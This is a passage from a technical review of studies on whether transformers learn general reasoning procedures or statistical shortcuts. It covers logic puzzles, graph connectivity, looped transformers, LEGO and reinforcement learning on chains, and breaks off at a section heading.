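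To check expressivity, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand. The first layer gives each rule three slots for conditions and one for its conclusion, filling unused condition slots with a dummy that is always true. Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. Three attention heads, one per condition, look for a fact or conclusion with the same adjective and copy its truth value. The copies are imprecise, between 0.8 and 1 for true and between 0 and 0.2 for false, so a small network adds them up to a sum s and computes

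10 · [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)],

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Three true conditions add up to at least 2.4, which gives 1. With one false condition the sum is at most 2.2, which gives 0.

This model solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, so lack of capacity does not explain why a trained BERT fails at six. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Van den Broeck that a transformer whose initial weights solve a logic task exactly can even lose that solution when trained on examples of the task.

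### Two samplers for the same puzzles

Choosing uniformly among all possible puzzles would be a poor way to generate data, because over 99.99 percent of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

- *Rule-priority* sampling first picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, then fills in the facts and rules at random and computes the label.
- *Label-priority* sampling first arranges the adjectives in levels and decides at random which are true. Each adjective above the first level gets a rule whose conditions come from the level below and have the same truth value as the adjective. The sampler then adds random rules, leaving out any that would prove a false adjective. The true adjectives in the first level become the facts.

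They generated 80,000 puzzles with each method for every number of steps from 0 to 6. They also trained a model on both sets together and tested it on a variant of label-priority sampling that produces more alternative proofs. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent by number of steps.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
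| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-priority variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

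Random guessing would score 50 percent. The model trained on label-priority puzzles did better on its own distribution than the one trained on rule-priority puzzles, but it transferred far worse. Training on both sets didn't produce a model that could solve puzzles from a third set, sampled differently.

Zhang and colleagues call the result a paradox because, by their account, each sampler can produce every puzzle. This is true of rule-priority sampling, but label-priority sampling seems to have a gap, judging by its description in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026). Suppose "kind" is a fact, "kind" implies "calm", and "kind and calm" implies "patient". "Kind" is then in the first level and "calm" in a higher one, so the rule for "patient" mixes levels. The sampler always gives "patient" another rule that doesn't mix levels, so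 it never generates a puzzle in which the mixed rule is the only rule for "patient". A model trained on label-priority puzzles is therefore tested on new kinds of puzzles in the rule-priority set. But the gap can't explain errors that a model trained on rule-priority puzzles makes on label-priority ones.

Even when every possible problem can appear in training, a learner may fail to identify the correct rule. György and colleagues show this with two rules for comparing random 30-digit binary numbers. One rule answers yes if the first number is larger than the second, the other if it is larger or equal. Yes and no are almost equally common, but the two rules disagree on only about one pair in a billion. With fewer than about 500 million examples, any learner has at least a 25 percent chance of failing to identify one of the two rules when that rule is correct.

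### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to features of the puzzles that correlate with the label. Their main example is the number of rules. An extra rule can add a proof but can't remove one, so a query is more likely to be true when there are more rules. In the rule-priority data, the query was true in half of the puzzles with 38 rules and in 93 percent of those with 80.

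Such a feature hurts transfer when its relation to the label changes between samplers. Vompa and Tammet measured this relation in their own versions of the two datasets as a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The number of rules whose conclusion is the queried adjective had a correlation of 0.49 with a true label in rule-priority puzzles but only 0.09 in label-priority ones. The correlation for the ratio of rules to facts was −0.14 in rule-priority puzzles and 0.44 in label-priority ones.

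To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced rule-priority set. For each number of rules up to 80, they discarded puzzles until half of the queries were true, while keeping the overall distribution of rule counts. These are the accuracies at six steps:

| Trained on | Rule-priority | Balanced rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
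| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first model's score fell 7.2 points on balanced puzzles, from 95.5 to 88.3 percent, while the model trained on balanced data lost only 2.6 points. The difference suggests that the first model used the number of rules. Zhang and colleagues say that nothing else can explain its drop, which is slightly too strong, because the second model also scored lower on balanced puzzles, so those puzzles are probably harder. Balancing the training data also improved transfer by about 11 points, but a large gap remained, so the number of rules explains only part of the failure.

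Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all such features is impractical because the number of puzzles that must be generated rises too quickly. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature have true queries, balancing them means keeping all the puzzles with false queries and an equal number with true ones. To end up with as many puzzles as before, the experimenter has to generate 1 / (2(1 − p)) times as many.

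| Puzzles with | True queries | Puzzles to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| Also an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| Also 58 rules | 99.1% | 56 times as many |

That estimate is for discarding puzzles, though, and editing them is less demanding. Vompa and Tammet edit each puzzle to make a near-copy with the opposite label. For example, they remove a rule that the proof needs and add one with the same conclusion whose conditions don't hold. In the rule-priority data, this reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the label from 0.28 to 0.02. However, the number of rules that conclude the queried adjective still had a correlation of 0.13 with the label, and a model might learn to recognise edited puzzles and treat them differently. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that nobody can be sure of having removed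 every feature, but their estimate doesn't show that large reductions are impractical.

### Does failure elsewhere mean the model has not learned to reason?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason". They argue that the correct rule is the same for both samplers, so a model that had learned it would do well on both. This proves that BERT had not learned an algorithmic solution, but it does not prove that BERT had learned only surface patterns.

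A program that applies rules could still fail the transfer test. It might perform four correct rounds of forward chaining, answer yes if it has found a proof by then, and otherwise guess from features such as the number of rules. This program would do very well on short proofs from either sampler. On longer ones, its accuracy would depend on the guesses, which might be good for rule-priority puzzles and poor for label-priority ones.

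The BERT trained on rule-priority puzzles behaved somewhat like this program. On label-priority puzzles its accuracy was at least 99.3 percent up to two steps and 90.4 percent at four, then fell steeply. Counting rules is unlikely to explain near-perfect accuracy under both samplers. Scoring true and false queries separately could tell us more, because a model that runs out of steps and then answers no would make its mistakes on true queries.

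The model trained on label-priority puzzles scored 53.0 percent on two-step puzzles from the other set, which two correct rounds of forward chaining would have solved. Some of these puzzles were of an unfamiliar kind, but a general method of applying rules would have worked on them too.

The data therefore indicate that the first model could apply rules over two or three steps under both samplers, but it relied partly on the number of rules and had no reliable method for six steps. The second model had learned something that worked well almost only on its own training distribution.

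The word "shortcut" does not distinguish rule counting from forward chaining that stops too early. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut as reasoning that works well on the training distribution and poorly on another, which is true of both.

György and colleagues argue that a system for deductive reasoning should aim for a stricter standard called *exact learning*, which means answering every valid input correctly. This is equivalent to performing perfectly on the worst possible distribution. The goal is sensible where a single error could be catastrophic, but scores of 57.3 percent and 99.9 percent both count equally as failures under this measure.

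### Models that transfer between samplers

Later models transferred much better when their training included written steps. György and colleagues trained a transformer on rule-priority puzzles together with forward-chaining derivations. It answered all its rule-priority test puzzles correctly and 99.9 percent of the label-priority ones. The same kind of model trained on answers alone did much worse on both. Writing out the steps lets the model apply one rule at a time instead of doing six rounds of forward chaining in a single pass.

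Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, found similar transfer on a harder logic problem, *satisfiability* (SAT). A formula consists of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the model must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. Pan and colleagues trained transformers with 70 million and 160 million parameters on solutions that make an assumption, derive its consequences, and go back when they reach a contradiction. They used three samplers:

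- The random sampler generates each clause independently.
- The skewed sampler favours some variables, and favours either the plain or the negated form of each.
- The marginal sampler produces pairs of formulas that differ in one token, where one formula is satisfiable and the other isn't.

Random formulas are usually satisfiable when they have few clauses per variable and usually unsatisfiable when they have many. All three samplers therefore kept the ratio of clauses to variables close to 4.26, where a formula is about as likely to be satisfiable as not.

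Each model was trained on formulas from one sampler and tested on formulas from all three, with 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. At least 99.1 percent of the answers were correct in each of the 18 combinations. The marginal pairs make this result especially convincing, because a rule based on overall statistics would be almost useless on them.

The written steps were less reliable than the answers. With 11 to 15 variables, the model trained on skewed formulas answered 99.8 percent of the marginal ones correctly, but only 86.1 percent of its solutions followed the procedure at every step. In at least 13 percent of cases, it reached the right answer despite an invalid step. Accuracy also fell sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training.

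Vompa and Tammet tested whether a model can transfer without writing out steps at test time. They trained small transformers on rule-priority puzzles of up to six steps. An eight-layer model that learned only from answers scored 87.9 percent on rule-priority puzzles and 56.8 percent on label-priority puzzles. The failure thus reappeared in a newer architecture. Pretrained open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters scored close to chance on label-priority puzzles of two or more steps when they had to answer immediately.

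Vompa and Tammet then made three changes. They let all tokens in the puzzle attend to one another, added the edited near-copies, and trained the model to produce both an immediate answer and a written derivation. The model couldn't see the derivation when giving its immediate answer. These are the accuracies of the immediate answers:

| Model | Rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, answers only | 87.9% | 56.8% |
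| 8 layers, all three changes | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| 24 layers, all three changes | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| 32 layers, without the derivations | 82.7% | 61.6% |

The last row shows that depth alone wasn't enough. All these models trained on puzzles from one sampler, so rule-priority data can produce a model that transfers almost perfectly. But derivations contain information about the rule that answers don't, so the result doesn't show whether answers alone could ever be enough.

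A model that succeeds with two samplers may still fail under other changes that leave the rule intact. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on similar puzzles with written steps, then replaced the variable names with tokens that had never occurred in training. The models failed because training had made the vectors for these unused tokens nearly identical, so they could hardly tell the new names apart. The researchers restored transfer by making it easier to copy tokens from the input, training on more varied names, and either freezing the vectors or resetting them periodically. A model can thus fail on a new distribution because it can't tell the symbols apart, even if it has learned to apply the rules.

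### Do equally good runs differ elsewhere?

If several rules fit the training distribution equally well, two runs with different random seeds might learn different rules. Their scores would then match on the training distribution but differ on another.

Vompa and Tammet provide some evidence of this. They trained an eight-layer model with derivations but without the edited near-copies, using three seeds. Mean accuracy was 97.5 percent on rule-priority puzzles (standard deviation 1.5 points) and 76.9 percent on label-priority puzzles (standard deviation 5.8 points). Chance in the choice of test puzzles can't explain the larger spread, because with about 7,000 puzzles it would contribute only about half a point.

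However, scores near 100 percent have less room to vary, and Vompa and Tammet don't give the scores of individual runs. The run with the best rule-priority score may also have had the best label-priority score. Three seeds are also too few to settle this.

Adding near-copies reduced the spread on label-priority puzzles from 5.8 to 1.2 points and raised the mean to 85.1 percent, even though the total number of training examples stayed the same. The near-copies made some shortcuts less accurate, which may have reduced the number of different rules that models could learn across runs.

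A simpler model shows more directly that the starting weights can matter. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) describes a transformer without the softmax, trained on one very restricted kind of linear system. Infinitely many settings of its weights minimise the training loss, but only some work on more varied systems. A model that started near one of those that do did well on the varied systems, while a model that started near a different minimum did worse. The experimenters chose both starting points deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often random seeds would produce such a difference.

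The training data can also determine which solution a model learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a task in which a rule based only on token positions gets every training example right but fails on other sequences. The paper proves that a simplified transformer does not learn this rule if the training data are diverse enough.

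## Changing the training data: the case of graph connectivity

For graph connectivity, Ye and colleagues worked out which training graphs push a transformer towards counting neighbours instead of following paths, and then tried training without them. Their paper first appeared in October 2025 as *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, using each graph once. The models were nearly perfect on new random graphs but failed on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node *cliques*, groups in which every node links to every other. Trying many training settings and adding layers didn't help.

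The training set contained nothing like the cliques, but it probably contained a few of the chain graphs, since a random graph of this kind has about a 3 in a billion chance of consisting of exactly two ten-node chains. These were far too rare to influence what the models learned.

### Why each layer triples the distance

To find the cause, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified model called the *disentangled transformer*. Each node has one token, which starts with two rows of numbers. One row marks which node it is, and the other lists its neighbours and the node itself. Together the tokens form the table h = [I, A], where I has ones only on its diagonal and A is the table of edges with self-loops. A layer computes

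Attn(h) = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h.

The matrix W replaces the queries and keys. The model appends the result to h instead of adding it, so it overwrites nothing. At the end, the model sums all the n × n blocks, and a positive entry (i, j) means it predicts that nodes i and j are connected.

If W is the identity matrix, then h hᵀ = I + A², and the first layer adds the blocks (I + A²)/n and (A + A³)/n. The highest power is A³, so one layer covers three steps.

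The chain 1–2–3–4 shows how this happens. Tokens 1 and 3 both list node 2, so they get a positive attention score. Token 1 then takes in the row of token 3, which lists node 4. Every row entering the next layer covers three steps, so that layer extends the range to nine, and L layers cover 3^L steps. A graph of two ten-node chains has a diameter of nine, the most that two layers can cover.

Ye and colleagues also proved that 3^L is the limit if no weight is negative. For every such model, there is a graph with diameter 3^L + 1 on which it makes a mistake, provided the graph can have enough nodes (23 are enough for two layers). The proof has two cases:

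- The model gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes in some graph. Without negative numbers, nothing can cancel this score later, so the final answer is a wrong yes. Only a limited number of nodes contributed to the score. Copying them into a new graph and arranging other nodes in a long chain gives a graph of the required diameter with the same mistake.
- The model never does this. Information can then travel at most three times as far with each layer, as in the chain example. Two nodes that are 3^L + 1 steps apart get a score of zero, and the answer is a wrong no.

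The trained models could use negative weights but had the same limit. With two layers, the simplified model was at least 99 percent accurate for pairs up to nine steps apart and unreliable beyond that. With three layers, the limit was 27 steps. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine steps.

### Separating paths from counts

Renumbering the nodes of a graph should only renumber the answers. If every layer respects this symmetry, W can contain only two kinds of computation.

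In the first layer, W consists of four n × n blocks. Renumbering the nodes must leave each block unchanged, so all its diagonal entries must be equal and all its other entries must be equal. Such a block has the form aI + bJ, where J is a table filled with ones. Ye and colleagues write the whole matrix as

W = A₁⊗I + B₁⊗J,

where A₁ and B₁ are 2 × 2 tables of the numbers a and b, and ⊗ replaces each number with a block multiplied by that number. (A₁ is unrelated to the edge table A.)

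Multiplying a table by J replaces every entry with the sum of its row. For A, that sum is the node's degree plus one for the self-loop, written d_i here. The attention score of nodes i and j therefore becomes

a₁₁ I_ij + (a₁₂ + a₂₁) A_ij + a₂₂ (A²)_ij + b₁₁ + b₁₂ d_j + b₂₁ d_i + b₂₂ d_i d_j.

The terms with a are zero unless the nodes are at most two steps apart. In deeper models they produce higher powers of A, and computing these powers is the correct algorithm. Ye and colleagues call these terms the *algorithmic channel*. The terms with b, the *heuristic channel*, depend only on how many neighbours the two nodes have and are positive whether or not a path exists. The last term is the product of two counts, much like the best counting rule for relation composition.

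In two cliques of ten, every d_i is 10, so d_i d_j is 100 for every pair, including pairs in different cliques. In two chains, d_i d_j is 9 for any two nodes that are not at an end, whether or not they share a chain. The heuristic channel therefore can't separate connected pairs from unconnected ones in either test.

The trained weights came close to this form in models with one, two and three layers, even though Ye and colleagues did not impose it.

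### Which graphs reward counting

The loss in the analysis turns a score z into a probability of yes, φ = 1 − e^(−αz), where α is a positive constant. A small increase in one of the b values raises the score of each pair (i, j) by some amount D_ij, which is never negative. The resulting change in the loss is proportional to

Σ D_ij over unconnected pairs − Σ D_ij (1 − φ_ij)/φ_ij over connected pairs.

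Gradient descent increases b if the result is negative and shrinks it if the result is positive. The factor (1 − φ)/φ determines how much a connected pair counts. It is 9 when the model gives the pair a 10 percent chance of a yes, 1 at 50 percent and about 0.01 at 99 percent.

Training therefore has two phases. At first the model underestimates all connected pairs, so their factors are large and both channels grow. Once it predicts the nearby pairs confidently, their factors approach zero, but the unconnected pairs still count in full and push the heuristic channel down. In a one-layer model trained on graphs with eight nodes, the first phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps, and the heuristic channel's share of the weights rose and then fell.

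Connected pairs more than 3^L steps apart disrupt the second phase. The algorithmic channel gives them a score of zero whatever its weights are, so their factor stays large. Only the heuristic channel can raise their scores, so training keeps strengthening it. The effect is clearest in a connected graph, which has no unconnected pairs to counteract it.

Ye and colleagues summarise this by saying that the algorithm wins if pairs within capacity (3^L steps) dominate the training data. Counting the possible long paths shows that fewer than one in five of the 20-node training graphs have a diameter above nine, and that fewer than 0.2 percent of all node pairs are that far apart. The models still failed on chains, so "dominate" must mean more than a simple majority. The factor could explain how such rare pairs have so much influence, since a pair to which the model gives a 0.1 percent chance of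 being connected counts 999 times as much as one at 50 percent.

This also shows why a score on fresh training graphs is a poor way to choose between the two solutions. A two-layer model that used only the algorithmic channel would be perfect on both chains and cliques, but it would get every fresh random graph with a diameter above nine wrong. A model that adds some counting could score higher on the random graphs, even though it fails on both chains and cliques.

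### What the proofs assume

Ye and colleagues don't fully prove that training on graphs within the model's capacity leads it to learn the algorithm. Their theorem that the heuristic channel disappears assumes that, at the end of training, the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones. This assumption is plausible when the model can learn all connected pairs, but they don't derive it from the graphs' diameters.

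The opposite result, that graphs beyond capacity strengthen the heuristic channel, has been proved only for connected graphs and only for a model whose b values are all zero. With 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, fewer than 2 percent of the graphs are connected. In the disconnected graphs, distant but connected pairs reward counting while unconnected pairs penalise it, and the theorem doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

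The convergence proof makes further assumptions:

- The weights start in the form A₁⊗I + B₁⊗J, with the same form in later layers.
- Every training step resets negative values to zero.
- The loss averages over all possible random graphs and includes a penalty on large weights.

The real models started from random weights, could have negative weights, and were trained on a finite number of graphs. The theory also leaves out the small networks between the attention layers of standard transformers.

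Even the "standard" transformers in these experiments used ReLU attention divided by n instead of the usual softmax. Softmax gives every token at least a little weight, so the exact zeros in the proof would not occur. It would take experiments to find out whether the remedy works equally well with softmax attention.

### Training only on graphs within capacity

The remedy is to discard every training graph with a diameter above 3^L, where L is the number of layers. In the one-layer model, whose capacity is three steps, this raised the algorithmic channel's share of the sum of squared weights to nearly 100 percent and kept the heuristic channel from growing.

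Ye and colleagues then retrained the standard two-layer transformer on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most nine. It now succeeded on the two chains, where the same model trained on unrestricted graphs still failed, and it also did better on the two cliques. The restriction makes two-chain graphs only slightly more common in training, so the improvement didn't come from seeing more of them. The architecture was also the same, so the choice of training graphs had caused the original failure.

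Removing too many graphs is also harmful. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer models on eight-node graphs with different limits on the diameter and tested them on pairs of short chains, whose length they apparently counted in steps:

| Largest diameter in training | Chains of length 2 | Chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Learned | Failed |
| 3 (the capacity) | Learned | Learned |
| 4 | Struggled | Struggled |

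Ye and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to transformers' general difficulty with problems longer than those in training. The formula for the attention score suggests a more specific reason, which is that the model doesn't need to learn the (A²)_ij term when the training graphs have a diameter of at most two. A token can cover two steps by attending to its neighbours and taking in their rows, which the A_ij term allows. Covering three steps requires the (A²)_ij term.

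The number of edges also matters. With a diameter limit of three, the models learned the algorithm when the edge probability was between about 0.1 and 0.32. Dense graphs are mostly connected, so they probably contain too few unconnected pairs to suppress counting.

The filtering doesn't have to be perfect. When Ye and colleagues mixed a small share of graphs beyond capacity back in, the simplified model still made perfect predictions on chains as long as the algorithmic channel had more than about 90 percent of the weights. They infer that there is a safe threshold but don't calculate it. For the standard two-layer model, the threshold must be very low, since fewer than 0.2 percent of pairs were beyond capacity in the original training data.

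The remedy makes the model reliable within its capacity but does not increase that capacity. It requires the experimenter to know the capacity in advance and compute the diameter of every training graph. Neither is difficult for small artificial graphs, but the equivalent for ordinary text is unclear.

Another approach is to keep the long paths but make the degrees useless as a clue. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses graphs made of a random 20-node tree and an identical copy with different node names. The model gets the root of one tree and two candidate nodes, one at the same position in each tree, and must choose the one that is connected to the root. The path can be up to 16 steps long. Both candidates have the same degree and depth, so comparing them by these features gives 50 percent accuracy.

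In other tasks, a different property of the data may determine what a model learns. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, for example, the more possible trigger tokens there are, the more diverse the data must be to keep a model from learning the positional shortcut. Saparov and colleagues also found that a small transformer can learn to search when it is trained on the right distribution.

### Learning a single graph from pairs of nodes

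All these models receive a new graph with every example. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) instead train each model on one fixed graph, without identifying its edges. Each example consists of two node names and a label for whether a path leads from one to the other. The model has to store the graph in its weights and work out the answers for pairs it hasn't seen.

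They compared two kinds of directed graph. A *grid graph* is like a city where every street runs one way, either north or east. You can get from one crossing to another if the destination is neither south nor west of the start. With more dimensions, you can get from one point to another if no coordinate decreases. The other kind consists of several separate chains.

A four-layer transformer learned a two-dimensional grid with 100 nodes almost perfectly, and wider models did better. On ten chains with ten nodes each, wider models fitted the training pairs but did no better on the test pairs, and their test loss rose. Larger graphs helped much more. These are the results for chains with an embedding of 256 numbers per node, along with the number of connected pairs in each graph:

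| Nodes | Chains | Connected pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 100 | About 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 450 | About 80% |
| 100 | 5 | 950 | Close to 100% |
| 200 | 10 | 1,900 | Close to 100% |

Grids with more dimensions were harder, especially with five dimensions. Again, going from 100 to 400 nodes helped more than widening the model.

The models with the lower accuracies in the table, 60 and 80 percent, may have learned little about which unseen pairs are connected. According to the pseudocode, the test set has 20 connected pairs, the same pairs reversed, and 40 unconnected pairs, each in both directions, so a model that always answered no would get 83 percent right. The written description gives 40 connected pairs, which would put that baseline at 67 to 75 percent.

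Roy and Saparov explain the difference between grids and chains by the way a model can represent the nodes. In a grid, each node needs only a few coordinates, and comparing them gives the answer. They argue that separate chains have no such simple representation. But by their own definition, any number of chains fits into two dimensions. For the chains 1→2→3 and 4→5→6, the following coordinates work:

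| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second coordinate | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Moving forward along a chain increases both coordinates. Moving to the other chain always decreases one of them, so the comparison correctly returns "no". With more chains, the first coordinate follows one order of the chains and the second follows the reverse order.

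A suitable representation therefore exists, and the models' success with 200 nodes suggests they can learn it or something equivalent. A shortage of training examples better explains the failures. The 100-node grid has 2,925 connected pairs, compared with 450 for the ten chains. With 50 nodes in ten chains, only 60 connected pairs are more than one step apart, and the test set holds out between a third and two thirds of them.

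The two studies reach opposite results on graph size because a larger graph affects each task differently. In Roy and Saparov's task, a larger graph supplies more training pairs from which the model can work out each node's coordinates. In the task of Ye and colleagues, a larger graph can contain paths too long for the model to follow, and training on these encourages it to count instead. A model can answer correctly for every pair in Roy and Saparov's graph by comparing coordinates, without following a path, but the coordinates it learns are useless for any other graph.

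## Testing longer chains and unseen combinations

Researchers use one test to see whether a model can solve problems with more steps than any in training. For example, a traveller who plans a five-flight journey by looking up one flight at a time can plan an eight-flight journey the same way. A separate test uses *held-out combinations*, which are combinations of rules that never occur in training, though each rule does. A traveller who understands flights and ferries can likewise work out a flight followed by a ferry without having seen that combination. The difference matters because, unlike a new two-step combination, a longer problem may need more layers than the model has or contain more tokens than any problem in training.

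### Making every extra step necessary

A ten-step problem is harder than a five-step one only if the model has to take all ten steps. If two flights connect the same airports as a ten-flight route, the longer route doesn't make the problem harder, so experimenters should measure a problem's length by its shortest path.

Nested true-or-false expressions have a similar weakness. In "true or (...)", the answer is true whatever the brackets contain. Suppose each level joins the inner expression to a random "true" or "false" with a random "and" or "or". The outermost level determines the answer half the time, and the outer three levels determine it in seven cases out of eight. A model that reads only these three levels, and guesses when they don't determine the answer, gets about 94 percent right, however deep the expression is.

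In chains of family relations, the length of the chain can give the answer away. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained models on shuffled sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob", mixed with irrelevant ones. The model had to judge whether a proposed relation between two people was correct. Each step between generations counts as +1 or −1, depending on its direction, and the sum determines the relation. Siblings, for example, have a sum of 0. If u of the K steps count as +1, the sum is

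u − (K − u) = 2u − K,

which is odd exactly when K is odd. A model could therefore reject "parent" for every two-step chain without working out who is related to whom. Chen prevented this with false candidates of the same parity as the correct answer, such as "grandparent" when the answer is "sibling".

### Repeating a single layer

Chen's model is a *depth-recurrent* transformer, a looped transformer that repeats a single layer. The experimenter can choose the number of repeats at test time, so a longer problem can get more computation.

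One of the tasks was reachability in directed graphs. Each node's token could attend only to itself and to adjacent nodes, so information crossed at most one edge per repeat. Chen trained the model on paths of 1 to 5 hops with 5 to 8 repeats, and computed the loss only from the final answer. For comparison, he trained a transformer with a fixed number of layers and one that learned when to stop repeating. The width in the table is the length of the embedding.

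| Model | 6 hops | 8 hops | 10 hops | 12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | 77% | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Learned stopping | 96–99.6% | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Chosen repeats, width 128 | 100% | 100% | Chance | Chance |
| Chosen repeats, width 256 | About 100% | About 100% | 84% | Chance |

The model of width 128 averages 75 percent across the four lengths, but it scores 100 percent at two of them and no better than chance (50 percent) at the other two.

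Up to 8 hops, this model needed at least as many repeats as hops, and with one fewer its accuracy fell to chance. At 10 hops, even 20 repeats didn't help. Chen attributes the limit to capacity, because wider models handled more hops. At width 384, all five runs scored between 88 and 100 percent on 10 hops.

Width can't be the whole explanation, since even these models scored no better than chance at 12 hops. Eight is also the largest number of repeats used in training, so the training range may have helped set the limit. Chen ruled out untrained vectors as a cause. The model adds a learned vector at each repeat to identify that repeat, and training never adjusted the vectors for later repeats. Replacing those vectors with zeros or with a trained vector changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

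The model with learned stopping failed for a clearer reason. Its number of repeats had been fitted to the training problems and grew little on longer ones, from about 3 for one-hop questions to only about 4.5 for questions of 8 to 12 hops.

Chen also tried computing the loss after every repeat, a common way to train deep models. At width 256, this raised accuracy on the training problems, averaged over all repeats, from 87.6 to 96.9 percent, but accuracy on 10 hops fell from 84 to 51 percent. After a single repeat, the models trained this way answered 65 percent of the 12-hop questions correctly, although information had crossed only one edge. They must have used a statistical clue, perhaps the number of edges at a node. Rewarding early answers encouraged this shortcut, and the models didn't learn the longer procedure.

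Repeating a layer mattered less on Chen's other tasks. With true-or-false expressions, a model trained on up to 8 levels stayed above 90 percent at 14 levels. It averaged 95 percent on the longer expressions, compared with 97 percent for a fixed-depth transformer with about six times as many parameters. Part of this success may come from expressions whose outer levels settle the answer early. On family relations, the depth-recurrent model was trained on 2 to 5 steps and scored at least 66 percent on 6 and 7 steps, but was close to chance at 9.

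### LEGO and learning after a shortcut

Yi Zhang and colleagues introduced *LEGO* (Learning Equality and Group Operations) in 2022. In this task, a model must work out the values of variables defined in terms of one another. For example, given c = −b, a = +1 and b = −a in shuffled order, it must output a = +1, b = −1 and c = +1. The researchers found that ALBERT, a version of BERT in which all layers share the same weights, did better than BERT on longer chains.

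In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) used LEGO to study how a shortcut affects later learning. In their version, each variable is an orientation of a triangle, and each step either leaves the triangle alone or flips it about one axis. They trained models on chains of four variables and tested them on chains of six.

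Both models learned to find the fourth variable. On the fifth and sixth, ALBERT did well and BERT scored about 50 percent, which is chance. A single average over all six variables would have given BERT about 83 percent.

Redman and colleagues then trained the same models on flips about a second axis, and later a third. ALBERT learned each new version faster than the one before. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs never learned the new versions. Both models forgot the old axis completely, but mixing in 1 percent of the old examples prevented this.

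A further test required the models to combine axes within one chain. Here the researchers used small models with six layers and one attention head per layer:

- ALBERT reached nearly 60 percent on the fifth variable when it had trained on each axis separately, with some old examples mixed in. Training on combined chains from the start gave 85 percent.
- When training combined the axes gradually, ALBERT did about as well as with combined chains from the start.
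- BERT did not catch up under the same gradual training.

Redman and colleagues conclude that BERT's shortcut had become entrenched. Their attention measurements fit this account, but the experiment compares two architectures, not the same architecture with and without the shortcut. Large BERT models also sometimes failed to learn even the version they were trained on, so unstable training may explain some of the difference. A more direct test would start BERT from two sets of weights with equal accuracy on the first axis, only one of which extends to longer chains.

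### Learning long chains from short ones

Models that write out their steps can extend a chain much further. In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates its own outputs and receives a reward for good ones, instead of copying correct outputs. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers this way on graphs made of two separate chains. The model received all the edges and a starting node, and wrote one node after another until it reached the end of either chain. It earned a reward if this was the end of the chain it had started on. The nodes it wrote on the way did not affect the reward.

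In one experiment, each chain had 12 nodes. Training used only starting nodes within four steps of the end, while the test included starting nodes up to 11 steps away. The model solved every test problem by following the edges one at a time.

Every problem has 24 nodes and 22 edges, so a longer route doesn't make the input longer. At each written step, the model has to find the edge that leaves the latest node, and an 11-step problem only repeats this operation more often. The result is therefore good evidence that the model learned a reusable step, at least when it can write each step down.

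Short chains mattered because an untrained model often jumps from one chain to the other. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward doesn't show whether its other steps were good. If each step has a 10 percent chance of a jump, a walk of four steps avoids jumping 66 percent of the time, a walk of 11 steps 31 percent, and a walk of 99 steps 0.003 percent.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer model. If every training problem requires at least a fixed fraction of the full chain, training time grows exponentially with the chain's length, but with enough short problems it grows only polynomially. The proof assumes that the model initially prefers forward steps to backward ones, but the experiments succeeded without the proof's simplifying assumptions.

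The researchers also trained a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters on arithmetic problems of increasing complexity. Training on levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6 percent accuracy at level 15, whereas training only on level 15 gave 52.9 percent. Training only on very simple problems did not carry over to the hard ones.

### Why a model can fail on longer inputs

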